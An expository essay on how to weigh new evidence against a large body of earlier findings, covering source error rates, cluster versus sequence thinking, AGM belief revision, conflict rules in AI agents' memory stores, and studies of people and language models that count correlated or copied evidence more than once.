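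One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

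Their main test case is particle physics. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the yearly risk of creating a particle that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far higher than the estimated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula includes the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea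 what value to give that chance.

Some published probabilities are far smaller than any argument could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody could show that the chance of an error in the reasoning is nearly that small.

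Ord and colleagues apply the point to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reader should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises it to about one in ten million. They recommend adding independent arguments, because two separate lines of reasoning are less likely to both fail than either one is to fail. Physicists did this in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate; that if they did not, the black holes would be unable to lose their electric charge; and that if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars would show that they grew too slowly to do harm.

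### Many weak arguments against one strong one

In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, Jonah Sinick (2013) applied similar reasoning to everyday judgment. He argued that people who look for one fairly strong argument and follow it will have opinions that swing as new evidence arrives. Many weak arguments that agree can justify high confidence if they are independent.

Confidence based on many pieces of evidence can be more stable than the same confidence based on one. Suppose one villager believes the well water is safe because of ten kit readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and another because of a single test with a ratio of 1,024. Both start at even odds, so both are now 99.9% sure. If the first learns that one of her readings was worthless, her odds fall to 512 to 1. If the second learns that her only test was worthless, she returns to even odds.

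Weak arguments are also easier to collect for a view that a person already holds, and someone who lives among people of one opinion will hear many arguments for it. Multiplying the arguments' likelihood ratios doesn't correct for this selection, so the arguments together are much weaker evidence than the product suggests.

### Cluster thinking and sequence thinking

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, drew a broader contrast in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model from her best guess at each question in a chain and accepts the result, even if one enormous number decides it. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, some of them crude, and gives more weight to conclusions that are more robust, meaning less likely to change with more information and thought. An uncertain perspective can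 have only limited influence, whatever number it produces. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a single badly wrong probability ruins a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson based a case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% probable. If one of them really deserved a probability of one in 100,000, Hanson's answer would be wrong by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky also points to forecasting systems that combine several models. If one model differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the programmers would look for a coding error.

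Cluster thinking often goes with what he calls regression to normality, which means that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be. His example is a drunk person who has concluded that he should jump from a height. The drunk person should distrust his reasoning, however large the promised benefit, because he would be using the same impaired judgment to correct it.

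A limit of this kind has roughly the same effect as the ceiling set by source error, and it doesn't require anyone to know the error rate. A villager who knows nothing about the laboratory can treat a claimed ratio of 990,000 much as she would treat 990. But Karnofsky gives no exact rule for how much weight an uncertain perspective may carry. He published a more formal version alongside the essay, but Owen Cotton-Barratt found apparent mistakes in it. Karnofsky also recommends cluster thinking for making better decisions, rather than for reaching correct beliefs. It may help the villager decide whether to drink the water without showing her how probable contamination is.

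Karnofsky credits sequence thinking with setting out assumptions where other people can attack them. It also lets someone follow a line of thought past expert opinion and common sense, which is where many new ideas come from. He thinks that people who rely on it often ask naive questions at first but end up understanding a subject more deeply, and he believes the world needs more of it than it needs additional cluster thinking. When a chain of reasoning is very robust, as in some engineering, the two styles agree. He admits that he resisted several ideas he later came to consider extremely important, because he had underestimated how much research supported them. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring and cluster thinking for the final choice.

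Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that cluster thinking can ignore enormous changes. For example, a charity that promotes space settlement might already have top marks for potential impact but lose on other criteria. If astronomers then discovered that the universe is 10<sup>22</sup> times larger than anyone had thought, the charity's marks could not rise, so it would still lose by the same margin. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinkers fail less often, but that they fail when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky replied that ignoring such a change could be perfectly rational when the estimate behind the large number is uncertain enough.

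### Whether the view blocks discoveries

The most serious objection to this view is that people who follow it would reject real discoveries. Hume himself wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. Price told a similar story about a king of Siam and drew the opposite lesson. The king's long experience of a hot country gave him little evidence about what water does in a cold one, so he had much less relevant evidence than he thought.

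Scientists have made the same mistake. Jaynes recounts that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky. Their knowledge of mechanics made the idea seem preposterous, while people who knew no mechanics saw no difficulty in it. Then in 1803 a fall of meteorites at L'Aigle in France left fragments that scientists could examine, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds.

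Defenders reply that their view delays acceptance of true discoveries but doesn't prevent it, because the ceiling limits each source separately. If a second laboratory tests a fresh bottle from the well, with its own independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and also finds contamination, the odds move from about 10 to 1 for clean water to nearly 10 to 1 for contamination. Earman notes that Hume allowed for this too, since he was willing to believe in eight days of darkness over the whole earth if the testimony was extensive and uniform enough.

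A discoverer can also remove the suspicion of error by letting others test the claim. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method that measured frequencies in signals with resolution orders of magnitude better than older methods. People did not believe them at first, and Jaynes later thought that a claim of a 50% improvement would have convinced them at once. He and Bretthorst gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing, and people came to accept it.

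Karnofsky adds that people can back a new idea before they believe it. He thinks most novel ideas are flawed but often contain an important insight, so some are worth betting on when the bet will lead to testing and refinement. When he helped start GiveWell, he expected to be wrong about many things that seemed true to him.

These replies work only if somebody can look again, so they help much less with an event that happened once and left nothing to examine. Waiting also has risks, which the villager can at least reduce by drinking something else until the second laboratory reports.

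## The case for giving the newest information priority

People who go by the strength of evidence and people who trust the larger body of it agree that an item shouldn't count for more just because it is the newest. But logicians gave the newest item priority in the standard theory of belief change, and programmers often do the same in the memories of AI systems.

### A theory in which the new item always wins

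In the early 1980s Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying how a legal code changes when a legislature repeals a law, and Peter Gärdenfors was studying how beliefs change. In 1985 the three published a joint theory, now called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it still forms the core of the field.

The theory represents a person's opinions as a belief set, without using probabilities. The set contains the sentences she accepts and everything that follows logically from them. Suppose a villager accepts that the kit read "clean" and that the water is clean whenever the kit reads "clean." Then her belief set also contains "the water is clean," even if she has never drawn that conclusion.

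Revision adds a new sentence and restores consistency. To revise by "the water is contaminated", the villager first removes "the water is clean". That sentence follows from the reading and her complete trust in the kit, so she also has to give up at least one of those. Then she adds the new sentence and its consequences. If she added it without removing anything, she would be committed to believing everything, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

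Most rules in the AGM theory of belief revision protect old beliefs. If new information contradicts nothing a person believes, she keeps all her beliefs. If it does contradict them, she first gives up those that rank lowest in "epistemic entrenchment", meaning those least useful for inquiry and explanation. Gärdenfors thought that she should generally give up a belief about a single fact before a belief in a law of nature.

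One rule protects the new sentence instead. The success postulate requires that the new sentence always belong to the revised belief set. In symbols, with K for the old belief set, p for the new sentence and * for revision:

p ∈ K * p

The ten clean tests can't prevent the report from being accepted, and neither could a thousand, because the only choice is which old beliefs to keep.

An example in *Belief Change* (Fermé and Hansson, 2018) shows what the success postulate excludes. Someone believes that Juan was born in Puerto Carreño, that José was born in Puerto Ayacucho, and that people born in the same country are compatriots. She then hears that Juan and José are compatriots. Later she opens an atlas and finds that the first town is in Colombia and the second in Venezuela. The error could be in one of the birthplaces, the claim that the men are compatriots, or the atlas. The success postulate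 requires her to accept the atlas because it came last. If she had read the atlas first and then heard that the men were compatriots, the postulate would have required her to accept that claim and allowed her to reject what the atlas showed.

### Checking the news before accepting it

Defenders of the postulate assume that somebody has already checked the new item, an assumption Friedman and Halpern spell out in *Belief Revision*. For Gärdenfors, a belief set contains what a person accepts, meaning what she treats as true, and she revises it only by a sentence she has already come to accept. On this reading, the villager revises her beliefs after someone has checked the label on the bottle and asked the laboratory to look at its records, not when the laboratory's letter arrives.

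*Belief Revision and Rational Inference* assumes that the old beliefs are less reliable than the new information, so that a person revises a weakly held theory with better information. Hans Rott gives a more practical reason in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, arguing that a person who never changed her beliefs would be very economical with them but could not deal successfully with the world. He concedes in a footnote that the postulate giving new information priority is too strict for a realistic theory.

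This defence makes the postulate reasonable by moving the difficult decision, whether to accept the new evidence, to an earlier stage. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a five-kilogram textbook and a half-gram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her belief after one experiment, though she might after several. Whether she accepts the result depends on what she already believes, so the old evidence has its effect before revision begins, in a step the theory doesn't describe.

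Friedman and Halpern also describe a way to keep the postulate without trusting every source. If a sensor may be faulty, a person can be certain of the reading and still uncertain about the state of the world. The villager can be sure that the laboratory reported contamination without being sure that the water is contaminated. Bayes' rule likewise gives the observed event a probability of 1 and recalculates everything else. The calculation that gave a 51% chance that the well is clean took the report's arrival as certain. With this restriction, the success postulate is compatible with giving the ten tests their full weight.

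### "An inordinate value on novelty"

The philosophers Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason objected to applying the rule to unchecked information. In a 1992 passage that Fermé and Hansson quote in *Criticism of the Model* (2018), they complained that the rule seems to place "an inordinate value on novelty". They called it capricious to accept every new item completely and then let it be removed as easily as any other belief. A villager who applied the rule to raw reports would believe the laboratory on Monday, the inspector on Tuesday if he told her the water was clean, and the laboratory again on Wednesday if it repeated its finding.

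*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the original theory's postulates also put no constraint on how a revision should depend on earlier ones. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates in 1997. Under one of them, if a second input contradicts the first, the person ends up with the same beliefs as if the first had never arrived. Once the villager had accepted the inspector's word on Tuesday, Monday's report would have had no effect on what she believed.

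Other logicians dropped the success postulate. *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) covers models in which new information gets no special priority for being new. In Makinson's screened revision, a person has a core of beliefs that no input can remove, and she rejects any sentence that contradicts the core. If the villager's core includes "this water has never made anyone ill", she will reject a report that it poisoned a child last year, but she can accept a report that it became contaminated this week. In credibility-limited revision, she accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of sufficiently credible sentences, and otherwise her beliefs stay the same. In semi-revision, she accepts a contradicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.

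A person can also accept only part of an input, as Fermé and Hansson proposed in *Selective revision* (1999). If told that the well contains a bacterium from the farm uphill, the villager might accept that the bacterium is there but not that it came from the farm.

These models allow for the conservative's suspicion of striking reports, but they don't specify which sentences belong in the core or count as credible. A villager who puts "the well is clean" in her core will reject the report even if twenty laboratories send it. Semi-revision comes closest to comparing a report's likelihood ratio with the prior odds, but it uses no numbers, so it can't show which is larger. Logicians are still developing such models, as in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026).

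### When the world may have changed

Newness is a better reason for priority when the facts can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If she hears that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if she hears that someone has since put a book there, the magazine may still be there too, so she should conclude nothing about it. Logicians call the first change revision, because she has learned more about the same situation, and the second updating, because the situation has changed.

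Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence. Sentences about different times need not contradict each other. The village's ten readings and the laboratory's report may all be correct if the well was clean in the spring and something contaminated it in the summer.

A new report can outweigh earlier evidence if conditions may have changed since that evidence was gathered. If the well cannot have changed since the kit tests, a report with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of contamination to only 9%. If there is instead a 5% chance that the well became contaminated after the last test, the probability before the report is 5.1%, or odds of about 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 99 gives about 5.3 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

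| Chance that the well went bad after the last test | Contamination before the report | Contamination after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% |

More of the old tests would hardly change the result. With a hundred clean readings instead of ten, the report would still make contamination 84% probable, because none of those readings bears on what happened afterward. A 5% chance of change limits the odds for clean water to 19 to 1, however much old evidence there is. A source's error rate similarly limits the weight of a single report, but the chance of change limits the weight of the whole body of old evidence.

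The villager needs evidence for the chance that the well has changed since its last test, or she could choose whatever figure suits her. If one well in twenty goes bad each year and the last test was a year ago, 5% is about right. If the last test was a week ago, the chance is only about 0.1%, and the probability of contamination after the same report is 16%. A flood during that week would be a good reason to raise the 0.1% figure.

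The date that matters is when the sample was taken, not when the result arrived. Suppose the inspector filled the laboratory's bottle on the day of the tenth kit test, and the report took a year to arrive. The report is the newest item, but it is no better evidence of changes since the sample was taken than the tenth reading is. Given the report, the probability that the well was already bad a year ago is 9%. Including the 5% risk that it has gone bad since then brings the total to 13%.

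The newest item can also be weak evidence. If the inspector uses the kit the day after a properly dated report and gets a "clean" result, the probability of contamination falls from 84% to 73%. Under a rule that the newest item always wins, the villagers would go back to drinking the water.

### Conflicts in an AI agent's memory

Designers of AI agents have to choose a rule of this kind. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks, often over many sessions, and it may keep a memory store of facts about its user and its work. Many stores file each fact as a value under a key, such as "Lisbon" under "home city". Sooner or later a different value arrives for the same key.

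The simplest rule is last-write-wins, in which the new value replaces the old one. Like the success postulate, it always accepts the new input. An append-only store keeps every value, and the model has to reconcile them when a question comes up. Other stores archive the old value as inactive, keep dated versions, or record that two values conflict and leave the conflict unresolved until more evidence arrives.

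Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against handling every conflict by keeping only the newest value. If a user moves from Lisbon to Oslo, the old value is outdated. If she explains that she never lived in Lisbon, the old value was a mistake, and the agent may need to reconsider whatever it inferred from it. The newest value gives the correct current city in both cases. But if a user wants quiet hotels for work and lively ones for holidays, both preferences are right, and keeping only the newest loses one of them.

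### Scores on MemoryAgentBench

Researchers often compare these rules on MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests that Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley introduced in 2025. Its conflict test gives a system a numbered list of 455 to 18,332 statements, some of which contradict earlier ones. Under the instructions, a larger number means a newer fact, and the system should use the newest one. Answering a question can take one fact or a chain of several.

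*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared memory rules on single-fact questions about the shortest list, with the same language model writing all the answers. Last-write-wins, which replaces an old value with the new one, scored 89.0%, and append-only memory scored 58.3%. The append-only store could return the old and new values together, and the model often gave the wrong one.

A system can gain from giving the newest information priority while still keeping the older information. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested a small model with a store that kept every statement, and it correctly answered 71% of the single-fact questions on the shortest list. When they labeled each statement with its order of arrival, the score rose to 94%. Their own system, which works out the current value as each statement comes in and also keeps the old values, scored 95%. On questions that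 chain several facts, it scored 41%, compared with 14% for the labeled list, where the model had to find the newest version again at every step.

These scores measure how well a system follows the benchmark's rule, which can require adopting falsehoods. One list contains the statement "The capital of India is New Delhi" and, later, "The capital of India is Grosseto," a town in Italy. Under the rule, Grosseto replaces New Delhi. Someone who weighed the new statement against everything else known about India would reject it, and would lose marks for rejecting most such statements.

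Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, tested the rule without a language model. Their program recognizes 35 sentence patterns, keeps the latest statement about each fact and looks up the answers. It answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80%). When they made it keep the earliest statement instead, it lost 526 of those correct answers.

They also found that the answer key sometimes breaks the benchmark's own rule. For example, the official answer to the question that depends on India's capital is New Delhi, although a newer statement has replaced it. In 67 questions, the program could reach the official answer only by using overwritten statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the key on 10% of those questions, compared with 85% of the ones the program solved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not examine how the model reached its answers, but a model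 that followed the instructions would show this kind of gap. A high score on the test is therefore good evidence that a system can keep track of order, but almost no evidence that it can distinguish a correction from an error. That matters more for language models that already favor text with later dates.

### Changes that nobody announces

Outside benchmarks, changes seldom come with serial numbers. Zhou and colleagues also simulated tasks in which the tool that works for a job changes without notice, so an agent finds out only when its usual choice fails. After a complete reversal, last-write-wins and append-only memory both succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. The last-write-wins store in this experiment recorded only successes, so the outdated entry stayed until the agent happened to find a tool that worked.

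Their own system succeeded on 95% of the tasks because it withdraws an entry after repeated failures. It drops an entry if the estimated success rate over the entry's whole history falls below 30%, or if the recent success rate, based on at least three results, falls below 34%. Under the whole-history test, an entry with ten successes would survive 24 failures in a row and be dropped at the 25th. The recent-results test removes it much sooner. This gives new information priority over a long record, but only after several new results point the same way, so one surprising failure does not erase ten successes.

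The advantage did not carry over to a test with changing user preferences, where the best version of the system did about as well overall as an agent with no memory.

### When the latest entry is the mistake

Overwriting does the most damage when the newest entry is wrong. Qin and Lu describe an agent that records a client's budget as $30,000 and then reads that it has risen to $50,000. A week later the user tells the agent that the $50,000 was an error, without repeating the earlier figure. If the store overwrote the $30,000, the agent has no earlier figure to restore. An append-only store still has it, but may not show that the $50,000 replaced it.

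Qin and Lu's system keeps the values it replaces, along with a record of what replaced what. In tests built on this pattern, it restored the right value every time it had stored the mistaken update, while a version that deleted the replaced values never did.

They also gave systems two reports that put one object in different places, with nothing to show which was newer or more trustworthy. Last-write-wins returns one confident answer, which is right half the time. Their system recorded both reports and flagged the conflict in every trial. After a later check resolved the conflict, it answered correctly 98% of the time, compared with 57% for a store that kept the raw reports and left the model to work out the answer.

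These tests stated each change explicitly, but people often mention changes in passing. The same approach did worse on long chat histories. When a small model did the recording, answers from the stored current values were right 53% of the time, compared with 69% when the system searched the original conversation.

The inspector has the same choice of rules for the village's logbook. If he replaces the ten clean readings with the laboratory's report, and the laboratory then discovers that it swapped two bottles, the village has no evidence left about its well. If he keeps the dated readings, enters the report beside them and marks the question as open, he can strike out the report and still have the ten readings.

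## Whether the earlier findings are independent of one another

The ten readings in the inspector's logbook come to 1,024 to 1 only if their errors have no common cause. But all ten came from the same type of kit, and its misses may share a cause. The kit reads "clean" for 45% of contaminated samples. Suppose that half of all contaminated wells hold a bacterium it cannot detect, so it reads "clean" there 90% of the time, as it does in clean water, and that it always detects the bacteria in the other half. The overall miss rate is still 45%, and one clean reading still has a ratio of 2, but so do ten clean readings together. The first reading rules out the wells with detectable bacteria, and the other nine can't separate the remaining contaminated wells from clean ones.

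The kit's error rates are the same whether the ten readings count as ten findings or one, so the villager can't tell which from the label. The manufacturer could find out by testing each contaminated sample several times. If the kit kept missing the same samples, its errors would have a common cause.

Different people's findings can overlap in the same way. Two medical papers may describe one trial, and dozens of newspapers may print one agency's story. Whether two findings are independent also depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, point out that two articles can share a measurement relevant to one claim but contain separate evidence on another. Two newspapers might print the same laboratory result on the village's water while each interviews its own doctor about illness there. Together they have one finding about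 the water and two about the illness.

Selective publication is harder to spot because nothing in the published findings looks repeated. If the inspector threw away every "contaminated" reading and stopped once he had ten clean ones, he would end up with the same logbook at any well, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. He would need about 11 tests at a clean well and about 22 at a contaminated one, so the number of used kits in his bin would be better evidence than the logbook.

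### The effective number of findings

Partial overlap is more common than complete overlap, and statisticians describe it with an effective number, meaning how many independent findings would be worth as much as the ones at hand. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. For k measurements of equal quality with normally distributed errors,

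effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two measurements, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The table applies it to the ten clean readings. The last column adds the laboratory's report, with the ratio of 99 that it has once false alarms from all causes, including swapped bottles, come to 1%.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of tests | Odds for clean water | Contamination after the report |
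|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 128 to 1 | 44% |
| 0.11 | 5 | 32 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.26 | 3 | 8 to 1 | 92.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 98% |

If the ten tests count as only three independent ones, the odds for clean water are 8 to 1. The report then shifts the odds to 99 to 8 for contamination, a probability of 92.5%. More readings from the same kit would hardly help, because the effective number of independent readings can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between readings. At a correlation of 0.26, a thousand readings count as fewer than four independent ones.

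The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no readings. Shao and colleagues calculated exact figures for such reports and found that the formula somewhat overstates their value. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports counted for as much as 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. The larger problem is that the villager doesn't know the correlation. A value of 0.05 would be hard to detect in practice, yet it raises the probability of contamination after the report from 9% to 44%. People who trust the larger body of evidence are relying on an assumption about how much its findings overlap, and a small error in that assumption matters more as the body grows.

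### Rebutting and undercutting

The American philosopher John Pollock used the term "defeater" for information that can take away a person's justification for a belief, and he distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the belief. In his example, someone believes an object is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The light doesn't show that the object is some other color, but the object's red appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red.

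The laboratory's report is a rebutting defeater, so it has to outweigh the ten tests. A proof that the kit cannot detect the bacterium in the report would be an undercutting defeater. The kit would then read "clean" just as often with that bacterium in the water as without it, so each reading's ratio on that question would be 1 instead of 2. Any number of ratios of 1 multiply to 1, so an undercutting item can cancel the evidence from any number of findings at once, provided they all depend on the thing it discredits.

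If the kit cannot detect this bacterium, the ten readings are not evidence about whether it is present, but they would still be evidence against other bacteria that the kit can detect. The kit's failure alone is also not evidence that the bacterium is present. A villager who learns of it goes back to the odds she had before the first test. If those were even, she ends with a 50% chance that the bacterium is present, and she needs the laboratory's report to get to 99%. Physicists were in a comparable position in 1956, when two theorists noticed that the existing evidence for a mirror symmetry called parity had no bearing on the weak nuclear force.

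An undercutting item can do much of this work before anyone has proved it. Suppose the villager gives some probability to the kit's being blind to whatever would be in her well, and otherwise treats its readings as independent:

| Chance that the kit is blind | Combined ratio of ten clean readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2 |

A 1% chance that the kit cannot detect the contamination is enough to bring the ten tests' combined ratio below the report's ratio of 99. At that chance, no number of clean readings could have a combined ratio above 100, just as a source's error rate limits the ratio of a single report. A rumor that the kit cannot detect the contamination may deserve a probability of a few percent, and 3% reduces the tests' combined ratio from 1,024 to about 32. A rumor that the well is contaminated, with a ratio of 5 or 10, would have left the odds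 for clean water above 100 to 1.

Critics can easily attack a large body of evidence by suggesting that its findings share a flaw. The suggestion deserves weight only to the extent that there is reason to believe it, and researchers can usually test it. If the findings all relied on the same kit to detect a bacterium in water, for example, somebody could add the bacterium to clean water and try the kit on it.

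### People who count one signal several times

People often overlook the overlap between sources even when someone has explained it to them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one other computer's. Anyone in the second group could double an average and subtract A's estimate to recover the other computer's, so the two groups had the same information.

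In one task, the first group saw four independent estimates, 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of 12 and one of the other estimates. These average 9.88 because the 12 now has five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Before starting, participants had to answer control questions correctly, including some on how to compute the averages.

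Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for allowing fully for the overlap, to 1, for averaging the four numbers as if they were independent. In their main experiment the median score was 0.68 with overlapping estimates and 0.05 with independent ones. Most people scored near 0 or near 1. Tripling the pay made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias. The effect was smaller in two later versions that changed the procedure slightly, with medians of 0.39 and 0.24.

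Enke and Zimmermann then looked for the cause. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, although this version was very easy because the average was the right answer. The bias came back when they added two redundant messages, even though finding the correct answer took no more arithmetic. In another version, participants received overlapping estimates in some tasks and independent ones in others, and were told to pay attention to which kind they were getting. That cut the average bias by almost half. The researchers concluded that most people can do the arithmetic but fail to notice the overlap or to think through what it means.

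Double counting leaves people's beliefs right on average but makes them vary too much. People who count A's estimate repeatedly guess too high when it is too high and too low when it is too low. In the village, the same mistake would make people too sure the water is clean when the kit misses the contamination, and too sure it is contaminated when a faulty batch gives false alarms.

### Repeated documents and language models

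This problem arises for language models when a search program adds documents to the prompt, since web pages often repeat one another. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, along with 15,058 documents supporting one answer or the other.

In the main experiment, each of four models first answered a question and then received up to ten documents that opposed its answer. The documents were either different pages or paraphrases of a single page. All four models changed their answers more often when they got the paraphrases:

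| Model | Different pages | Paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama, different pages worked better when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. The effect was weaker if the prompt already contained one document on each side. The models then needed more evidence before they switched, and Llama gave more weight to different pages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still favored paraphrases in certain settings. Naphade suggests deliberately retrieving documents that disagree with one another.

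When given one document supporting their initial answer and one against it, models were slightly more likely to keep that answer if the supporting document came first. For Llama the difference was 3.5%.

Naphade also asked the models which side each document took. They answered correctly about 76% of the time, but their accuracy was especially low when nearly all the documents took the same side. A striking contrary item usually appears in that situation, and a model that misreads it cannot weigh it properly against the rest. Llama correctly named the document whose removal would change its answer most on only 26% of questions, so asking a model what influenced its answer is a poor way to find out whether it has counted the same evidence twice.

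Exact copies can also turn doubt into belief. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged false news reports about invented people and could answer "true", "false" or "unsure". The model phi4 called a false story true 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro rose from 11% to 59% with three copies, and to 100% with three differently worded reports. A note that the copies were reprints of one wire story helped one model a good deal, but made no significant difference to two others.

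Even the way software divides a text can change how much it influences a model. Retrieval programs usually pass documents to a model as separate labeled records. Liu and colleagues tested six fairly small open models in 104,402 trials. In their central experiment, four models read the same 160 words in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

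Much of that effect came from the extra labels and formatting. When the researchers made the two versions equal in length and layout, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though it kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons. It was less consistent in a test with fictional products. Splitting up four write-ups of a single advertising brief helped the product with three of the models and hurt it slightly with the fourth. With four independent reports, splitting raised one model's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

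Liu and colleagues also compared four copies of one document with four different documents. The four copies moved the models' choices by 9 to 52 points compared with a single document. In the four models of the central experiment, four different documents moved choices only 0.4 to 16 points further than four copies did. Telling the models to count each source once reduced the effect of the copies by a worthwhile amount in only three of eight cases.

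A model may recognize that two papers overlap and still fail to allow for it when weighing the evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 two papers about the same medical trial. When asked directly, it identified the independent study in all ten runs for each of three sets of cases. But when it had to combine the evidence, it gave the second paper too much weight in all five runs. In a later test, an instruction to group papers by study cut that error from four in five to none. These results come from small numbers of runs.

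### Double counting against exact answers

None of these experiments shows exactly how much a model should have changed its belief, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a web page. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the evidence. In each of 2,976 puzzles, a hidden state was either 0 or 1, and two sources gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the correlation between reports from one source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt stated all of this and the starting probability, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer and compare the model's with it.

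Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but one or two of the puzzles. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source were worth, and how many Haiku in effect took them for:

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
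| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, did even worse at a correlation of 1, where they treated three identical reports as about 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively. GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight, and more than half of its answers repeated the starting probability.

The researchers then added a common remedy, an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. This instruction is right when the later reports are copies, but wrong when they contain new information. With independent reports, Opus and Sol went from almost no error to a typical error of about 21 percentage points because they followed it faithfully. Haiku's typical error fell from 18 points to 3 at a correlation of 1, but rose from 12 points to 21 at a correlation of 0. A milder note, which warned against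 both overcounting and undercounting, did almost no harm to any of the four models but helped Haiku much less.

The village must also choose whether to count its ten readings as one finding or as ten independent ones. The first gives odds of 2 to 1 that the water is clean, and the second gives 1,024 to 1. Counting them as one avoids giving copied readings extra weight, but it discards real evidence if the readings are partly independent.

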